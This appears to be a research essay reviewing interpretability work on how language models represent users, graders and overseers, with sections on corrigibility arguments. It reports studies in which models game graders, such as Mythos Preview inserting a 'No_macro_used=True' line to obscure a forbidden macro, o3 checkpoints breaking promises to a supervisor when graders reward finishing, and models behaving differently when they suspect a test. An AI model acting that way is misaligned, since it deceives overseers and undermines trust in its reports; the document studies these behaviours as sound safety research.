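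Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns across 465 real Claude Code transcripts. But coding sessions seldom resemble safety tests, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real conversations with more at stake. A model might therefore also represent a real person in crisis as a test case.

Anthropic also subtracted from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview the directions for test awareness, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model then cooperated somewhat more with users who wanted to misuse it, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This may mean that the model behaves slightly better when it suspects a test. However, many safety tests feature a malicious user, so the subtracted directions may have included suspicion of the user. Removing that suspicion could have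 made the model more cooperative, just as Llama refused less often when Holmov and colleagues edited its perception of the user's intent.

### Silent reasoning about a grader

During training, the audience is often a grader, a program that scores the model's answers and may itself be a language model. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the NLA described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

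Anthropic did not test whether a representation of the grader caused the trick. The variable's name also reveals the motive, so the verbalizer could have inferred the rest from it.

The June system card adds causal evidence from a different version of Mythos 5. As training progressed, the NLA's output mentioned a grader more often in the coding exercises whose graders were easiest to exploit. Most of these mentions only noted that a grader existed, but some described ways to exploit it. Anthropic checked these readings against simple directions. One example was the difference between "The Assistant is writing code" and the same sentence with "in a training episode" and a mention of grading added. Transcripts that the NLA flagged also aligned more closely with these directions.

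Subtracting directions of this kind made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, while the substance of its solutions seemed to change little. The third habit is the most relevant to a user model, because these declarations appear to be for the user's benefit but depended partly on a representation of the grader.

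### When the user and the grader want different things

A good answer usually satisfies both the user and the grader, so observers can tell from a model's behaviour which one it is following only when the two want different things. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the user asks for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewards even ones. The paper also describes a model whose written reasoning about reward went through several layers of what "they" would want it to think, so a model can treat its unseen judges as having beliefs and plans.

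Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this conflict to Opus 4.6. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the NLA's description of a token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model chose odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. But the behaviour is fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. The model may also have read the formula as an instruction from the operator that overrides the user's request.

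OpenAI calls reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen "metagaming", and found that it increased during the training of its o3 model. To test whether such reasoning affects models' behaviour, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about graders by fine-tuning them on invented documents. The paper used fine-tuning rather than stating a grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test.

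Instilling one belief at a time gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that graders reward a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The team therefore trained two copies with opposite beliefs. In one, graders prefer style $f$ and users prefer the alternative, $\neg f$. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$, the gap is

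$$R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, U_f)$$

where $G$ stands for graders and $U$ for users. A positive gap means that the model sides with graders. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of graders grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap between users and the leadership changed much less.

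In another experiment, graders and the leadership disagreed about honesty, and the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed graders would reward. The method is less reliable for detecting loyalty to users. When the team trained a model to please users, the measure still ranked graders slightly above users on three of four tests, although the model had moved towards users compared with the original model.

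The "users" in the documents are the worldwide community of programmers who use AI assistants. The experiments therefore contrast graders with users in general, not with the person in the conversation. Højmark and colleagues expect capable models to represent the user, the grader and the developer separately, but their method assumes this, and they did not look for these representations in the activations.

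A model can even side with the user to please a grader. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should follow the users because graders would reward that.

### Separating the person served from the judge

Much of the behaviour that seems to come from a user model could come from a representation of whoever grades the answer. If graders reward simple explanations for beginners and reassurance for frightened people, a language model that predicts the grader's verdict will provide both. It still needs information about the user to predict the verdict, but the user's needs would affect the answer only as far as the grader cares about them.

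One test would check whether a model puts a grader's preference above a user's need. One copy of the model would learn from documents that graders prefer red and green charts, and another that they prefer blue and orange ones. A user would then mention being colour-blind and later ask for a chart. If the model serves the user, both copies should avoid red and green. If only the first copy used those colours, it would have followed the grader's preference instead of the user's need, even if a probe could still read the user's colour-blindness from the activations.

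Ablation could test whether the model's offer of help in the credit union conversation depended on an imagined judge. Researchers would remove the directions for evaluation and grading, using random directions as a control, and check whether the model still offered help. They would also ask it how the user was feeling. If it still reported distress but no longer offered help, the offer would have depended on the imagined judge. If the reported distress disappeared too, the removed directions would also have carried information about the user.

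An experiment on recognised individuals could put the same name in three roles. Askell could be the user, the person who will score the answer, or the author of a document that an ordinary user has open. If Claude's confidence fell equally in all three cases, it would be reacting to the name. If it fell only in the first two, that would point to a general representation of the audience. If it fell only when she was the user, that would be the best evidence that Claude distinguishes the person asking from the person judging. Patching activations between the first two versions could then show where the network represents her role.

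## Whether the parts form one concept of a person

A model could represent its user's gender, mood, knowledge and purpose, and use all of them in its answers, without representing one person who has them all. It may have a unified concept of the user, in which each attribute is evidence about the others. It may infer and use each attribute separately. Or it may rely on stereotypes, so that a single cue leads it to assume the whole profile of a familiar kind of person.

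An experimenter can compare these hypotheses by editing one attribute. Suppose they change the model's estimate of a user's education from school to university without changing the text. The table shows what should then happen to the model's estimate of the user's income under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | The user has not mentioned money | The user has said they earn very little |
|---|---|---|
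| Unified concept | Rises about as much as a degree predicts | Hardly changes |
| Separate attributes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Stereotype | Rises to that of a typical graduate | Rises as well |

A unified concept of a person also keeps facts about the user separate from facts about other people. If the user mentions a friend's degree, the model's estimate of the user's income should not change, but a stereotype linking degrees to income might raise it anyway.

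None of these hypotheses requires deciding whether a model really understands people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer, an approach known as the intentional stance. Holmov and colleagues cite this approach to defend their method and add a causal requirement that changing a representation must predictably change the model's beliefs or behaviour. By this standard, a model has a unified concept of its user if assuming one predicts the effects of editing its representations better than the other two hypotheses do. The concept doesn't have to resemble human thought or sit in one place in the network. But the test has to include unusual people, because a stereotype is enough to predict most answers about typical ones.

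### What moves when one attribute changes

In Llama-3.1-8B, edits by Holmov and colleagues flipped 78% of answers about the target attribute and 37% of answers about the other twelve. Random edits flipped 13%, so general disturbance probably doesn't explain all the spillover. At first sight, the spillover suggests that the model doesn't represent the attributes separately.

The way the researchers built the edits weakens that conclusion. Each edit adds the difference between the average user vectors of two groups of conversations, such as those for "university" and "school". Suppose the model stored every attribute $j$ along its own direction $u_j$, with no connection between them. The difference would still be

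$$\Delta = \delta_{\text{edu}}\,u_{\text{edu}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{edu}} \delta_j\,u_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the average difference in attribute $j$ between the two groups. If the model also took most of the university-educated users to be better off, the edit would add income along with education, and strengthening the edit would strengthen both. A loose set of attributes could therefore produce the spillover too. Matching the two groups on the other twelve attributes before averaging would remove most of this problem.

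The four directions for intent, trust, error tolerance and hostility are nearly identical, but they form only 12 of the 156 ordered pairs of attributes. If every pair counted equally, these 12 could contribute at most about 8 of the 37 points.

A flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of a change. An edit towards "university" that moved a user from middle to low income would count the same as one that moved the user to high income, though only the second fits what a degree normally suggests. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) has a more informative design, although it studies the assistant's persona, not the user. It steers one personality trait, measures how far the others move per unit of change in the target, and compares the result with how the traits go together in people. Doing this for users would require survey data on how education, income and politics are related. Close agreement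 with the survey data would show that the model doesn't represent these attributes separately. The model could still be relying on stereotypes, many of which are roughly right on average, so the experiment would also need users who have stated facts that don't fit the pattern.

Holmov and colleagues give the spillover figure for Llama alone, not for Qwen3-8B or OLMo-3-7B.

### Cues that belong to someone else

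The evidence for stereotypes is stronger when the cue comes from the text. Language models tend to produce words related to irrelevant parts of a prompt, a tendency researchers call semantic leakage. For example, a model told that someone likes yellow may make that person a school bus driver. The model could be fitting the details about one person together too closely. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tests that explanation by attaching the cue to someone other than the person the model has to describe, and finds that the leakage persists. Stereotypically feminine or masculine concepts also push the model towards the matching gender just by appearing in the context.

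A unified concept cannot produce this effect, because somebody else's favourite colour is not evidence about the person in question. However, a model could have such a concept and still be influenced by word associations. Viégas and Wattenberg reported that a probe for socioeconomic status distinguished a user who owned a Rolls-Royce from one whose friend's friend owned it. The model's activations may distinguish the two people while the words "Rolls-Royce" also affect its answer through a different mechanism.

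Researchers could separate the two influences by measuring how much "I own a Rolls-Royce" changes the hotels a model recommends, then subtracting the change caused by "my neighbour owns a Rolls-Royce". The remainder would be the part that depends on whose car it is. If it were close to zero, the model would be responding to the mention of the car, regardless of who owns it.

Gemma's readings in *Reading Between the Prompts*, where six stereotypical items could outweigh a stated identity, also favour the stereotype hypothesis.

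### One summary of the user or many traces

Some researchers have built models that represent a person with a single vector, though a unified concept need not take that form. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) introduced HaRT, a transformer that keeps a vector called the user state. Unlike ordinary chatbots, which have no such component, HaRT updates this vector as it reads more of a person's writing and uses it to predict that person's next words.

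Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, tested how much the user state reveals about writers' feelings. They used 10,090 short essays in which 120 service workers described how they felt, and 1,837 essays in which 180 people reacted to news articles. From the user state, linear models predicted the writers' own ratings of how pleasant and energetic they felt, or of their empathy and distress. No writer appeared in both the training and the test data.

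Predictions of a person's average ratings from HaRT's user state had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual averages. The correlation was 0.60 for predictions from the average of HaRT's token vectors, and 0.53 for predictions from the same average in GPT-2, an ordinary language model. Soni and colleagues conclude that the user state is rarely the best representation by itself but improves the token vectors that HaRT computes using it.

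Averaging may help partly because it smooths out noise across thousands of tokens. HaRT's lead over GPT-2 may also come partly from its training on text grouped by author. Still, even though HaRT reserves a slot for the user, much of the information about that person was easier to find in the network's ordinary processing of their words. Researchers who examine only the last token of a chatbot's prompt, as many do, could miss much of this information. This doesn't support the hypothesis that the attributes are separate, because the model can still combine scattered information when it answers.

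### The default user

Holmov and colleagues also averaged all their user vectors and applied their probes to the result. In all three models, the probes classified it as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. The researchers call this the default user. Only the "benign" label had high confidence, at 0.98.

Individual vectors were close to the average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.92. At a similarity of 0.9, the share of a vector's squared length that sets it apart from the average is

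$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

which matches the researchers' estimate that only about 20% is specific to the user.

The other 80% may have little to do with users. Activations in transformers generally point in similar directions whatever the text is about, and compressing them can preserve this similarity. Passing instruction manuals and news reports through the same map would show how much of the average is common to all text. The researchers suggest the default reflects the ordinary chats in their data, but more than half of their conversations were adversarial prompts, and the average was still benign.

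The default also seems more like a person than it should, because a list of the most likely answers to thirteen separate questions would describe a middle-income European man even if the model never combined them. A better test is how the defaults change when a user reveals something. If a user mentions living in Lagos, a model with a unified concept of a person should replace "European" and also revise the expected income and politics. If the model represents the attributes separately, the expected income and politics would stay the same. If it relies on a stereotype, they would be replaced with a stock picture of a Nigerian.

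### How similar user vectors are across models

If being a person is a natural way to organise what people write, different models should arrive at similar user vectors. Holmov and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors without having to match their individual numbers. For each model, it subtracts the average user vector and then computes how similar every pair of conversations is:

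$$K_{ij} = \langle v_i - \bar{v},\; v_j - \bar{v}\rangle$$

If $L_{ij}$ is the corresponding table for another model, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA score is 1 if the similarities between users in different conversations are the same in both models, up to an overall scale. Rotating all of one model's vectors doesn't change the score. The default user doesn't affect it either, because CKA subtracts each model's average vector.

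The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.75. When the researchers shuffled one model's conversations so that they no longer matched the other model's, the score was 0.01.

CKA can be misleadingly high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even unrelated representations get a positive score, which grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Choosing the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score further. After they corrected for both effects, much of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared, though the models still represented the same items as close neighbours. Neither problem is serious here, because the expected chance score is around 0.02 with 128 dimensions and about 7,000 test conversations, and the comparison used one layer per model, chosen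 for other reasons.

The shuffled baseline only rules out the absence of any relationship, however. All three models read the same conversations, and anything they all register, such as topic, language or length, raises the score. The mixture of conversations makes this worse. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation, and the contrast between jailbreak prompts and ordinary chats is probably among them. Suppose two models shared only that one axis. If it carried a share $s$ of the variation in each model, and the rest were spread evenly over $m$ unrelated directions, the score would be about

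$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/m}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 50$, this is 0.76. A single shared distinction between hostile prompts and ordinary chats could therefore produce the published figure, even if the models represented everything else differently. Computing CKA on the ordinary chats alone would test this.

Using the same questions for every model also contributes to the agreement. Training made each model's user vector encode that model's answers to the same thirteen multiple-choice questions, and on eight of them all three models had the same most common answer. Models that give similar answers will tend to place the same conversations close together, however they arrived at those answers. It would be useful to compare these vectors with ones trained on questions that aren't about the user, such as the subject and formality of the text. If those vectors agreed across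 models just as well, the score of 0.75 would not be evidence of anything specific to users.

Holmov and colleagues then translated user vectors from one model into another. They averaged the vectors for each answer, such as "university" or "low income", and found the rotation that best aligned one model's averages with the other's. When the two models disagreed, the translated vector gave the first model's answer 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

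They describe this as the target model adopting the other's belief, but they only used a probe to read the translated vector. They did not write the vector into the target model and ask it a question. They also fitted the rotation to the same answer categories they tested it on. With at most 44 averages in 128 dimensions, a rotation has a lot of freedom to line them up. A stricter test would fit the rotation on twelve attributes and translate the thirteenth. Success would show that the attributes are related to one another in similar ways in both models, which there would be no reason to expect if the attributes were separate.

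### Reading a user model at turn 50

These measurements rely on a direction keeping the same meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the meaning can change, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They studied facts and ethics rather than users, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers attached both "Yes" and "No" to each of a set of factual questions and trained a linear probe to recognise the true answers from the activations. A first version of the probe failed as soon as a user declared it "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, because the false answers then looked true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, to obtain a direction that followed the facts whatever the model had been told to say. They summarised its performance as

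$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe rates false answers above true ones.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but turned negative within a few turns on questions about the subject of each conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way.

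| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

Gemma had not written these conversations, but one it did write had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Stories about similar subjects changed the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. The shifts were larger in the 27B and 12B models than in the 4B one. A steering direction that made the model say "yes" to questions about chakras at the start made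 it say "no" after the conversation, although the consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal.

Nobody has run this experiment on user attributes, and its conversations were few and extreme. The result could still matter for monitoring, because most user probes are trained on short conversations and a monitor would have to work on long ones. If the probe's reading for a user's age moves from 30 to 60 by turn 50, the model may have new evidence about the user, it may have started to play a different role, or the direction may no longer represent age.

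Researchers could test this with an attribute that stays fixed, such as age, using conversations in which users state their age in the opening message and then talk about other things for 50 turns. If the original probe failed at turn 50 but a new one trained on late turns succeeded, the information would still be there in a different form. If both failed, the model would either have lost the information or hold it at earlier tokens until it was needed. Asking the model for the user's age would help distinguish these two possibilities.

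Asking a model about its user also has limits in long conversations. *BayesBench* (2026) tests how models update their estimates as evidence arrives over many turns, and cautions that multiple-choice answers are not a direct readout of an internal belief. It also finds that models can make better predictions when the prompt states their own latest estimate. A model may therefore be able to report something about its user at turn 50 that it does not fully use when it continues the conversation.

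### Pointing an AI at its overseer

Some alignment researchers hope that AI systems will learn what people are and what they want just by learning to predict the world. Developers would then only have to direct a system towards a concept it already has, in this case the concept of an overseer, the person whose instructions and corrections the system should accept. The claim that systems will learn this concept comes from John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default*, and the claim that an imperfect version of it may be enough comes from Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility*.

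1. Humans and their intentions are a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about something that matters elsewhere and drops the rest. People need the concept "tree" and not the position of every molecule in a tree, and the same goes for "human".
2. A system trained to predict will learn this abstraction in a simple form, such as a direction in its activations. Wentworth gives this about a 70% chance for human values.
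3. Training on human feedback will then make the system use that concept as its goal. Wentworth gives this 10% to 20%, assuming that the system has the concept.
4. The goal only has to be approximately right. An AI that roughly wants what its overseer wants will know that the overseer would like the remaining errors corrected, and will help. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction.

Wentworth's two estimates multiply to between 7% and 14%, and he gives the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. Christiano's argument does not depend on natural abstractions as such. He argues that an AI needs only a modest understanding of people to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want to be deceived.

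*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a concept must carry over from one mind to another. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural if $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$ once $\Lambda$ is known, and if either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas is an example, since it can be measured from any large portion of the gas and accounts for everything that distant portions have in common.

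If Bob's variable explains the connection between the two observations, it must contain the information they share. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ each reveal $\Lambda$, Bob's variable must determine $\Lambda$ too. The conditions are also necessary for a guarantee. Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as the hidden variable, so Alice's concept is certain to translate only if it can be recovered from each observation alone.

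For a user, $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be two separate conversations. Gender comes closer to being natural than most attributes, yet GPT-3.5 identified it correctly from about 300 words in only 86% of cases. The uncertainty that remains, for an attribute that starts with one bit, is at most

$$-0.86\log_2 0.86 - 0.14\log_2 0.14 \approx 0.58 \text{ bits}$$

whereas an exact natural variable would leave none. Longer texts and better readers would reduce this. The user's current purpose is a harder case, because somebody may want a recipe in one conversation and legal advice in the next. Only values that last could be natural across a person's conversations, and those are what researchers have studied least.

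The findings about user models bear mainly on the second premise. They show that models encode many facts about people in forms that simple methods can read and sometimes edit. But an overseer is a particular person with intentions, so the three hypotheses affect the argument differently. If models have a unified concept of a person, training would have a suitable target. If they have separate attributes, training might target only a few, such as the overseer's mood or stated opinion, and leave out what the overseer would want on reflection. If they have stereotypes, the system would serve the typical person of the overseer's kind.

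The similarity between models' user vectors adds little support for the first premise, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and the experiment compared the models with one another, not with people. The drift over conversations matters for the third and fourth premises. If training attached a goal to a direction whose meaning later changed, the system might serve its overseer at turn 1 and something else at turn 50.

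### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it

The main objection to the third premise is that a concept in a model's picture of the world need not appear in its goals. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without wanting to fulfill them. In a comment on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can robustly give an AI the goals its builders intend, even if the AI has a concept that fits. Wentworth agrees about current training methods but is more hopeful about other techniques.

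*Alignment By Default* describes how training could go wrong. Ratings record what raters approve of, which isn't always what they want, so a system that models the rating process can score better than one that models the raters' wishes. Wentworth hopes the ratings are good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn the rating process instead. He concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

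In Kwon's study, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes criticised users' work even though its activations represented their wish for recognition, which shows that a model can represent what a user wants without acting on it.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that a system can know what helpfulness means without being motivated by it. But language models learn such concepts before developers train them to be assistants, and Carlsmith argues that this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. By contrast, evolution could not make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith also thinks that developers can aim for something easier than human values as a whole. An AI that follows instructions and rejects options for seizing power could be safe even if its motives were rather strange.

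This reply makes the third premise more plausible but doesn't show that it holds, because training can draw on a concept of the grader as well as on concepts that form early.

Yudkowsky also questions the earlier premises. He expects an AI to share human concepts of things like electrons, but thinks it is less likely to share concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand", human values and corrigibility. A commenter answers that predicting people efficiently requires a model of their goals, however alien the predictor is. That seems right for goals that show in behaviour. But the same commenter sees little reason to expect the AI's representations of those goals to be related to its own values.

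### A person, a role or an audience

A system could also care about the right person in training and still have the wrong concept of that person. It might track whoever is in the user's position in the conversation, or whoever will judge the answer. In training, this is nearly always the person it should serve. The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow the current speaker, Gemma's factual readings follow the role it is playing, and several models respond to an imagined grader. If an AI were loyal to whoever held the overseer's position, it would be loyal to anyone who stole the overseer's account.

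One reply is that a role may be the right thing for an AI to represent. When a company replaces the employee who supervises an AI, the AI should accept corrections from the successor and not from the person who left. To do that, the AI must represent how someone comes to hold the role as well as who is typing. Another reply is that a concept of a person can be built from a role and a record of who currently holds it. People do this when they think of "my doctor" and still notice that a different doctor has come in.

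A handover would test whether models do this too. Suppose Ben tells an assistant that he is vegetarian and asks it not to delete any files. Then a message arrives in the same conversation: "This is Anna, I'm covering for Ben today. Can you order lunch for me?" A model that represents only "the user", whoever is typing, would order Anna a vegetarian meal. A model with a concept of each person would ask what she eats, and would still order a vegetarian meal if she then wanted lunch for Ben. If Anna next asked it to delete the files, the model would have to work out whether covering for Ben gives her the authority to overrule him. Researchers could also repeat the conversation with Ben returning under a new account, and check whether the model still used what it had learned about him.
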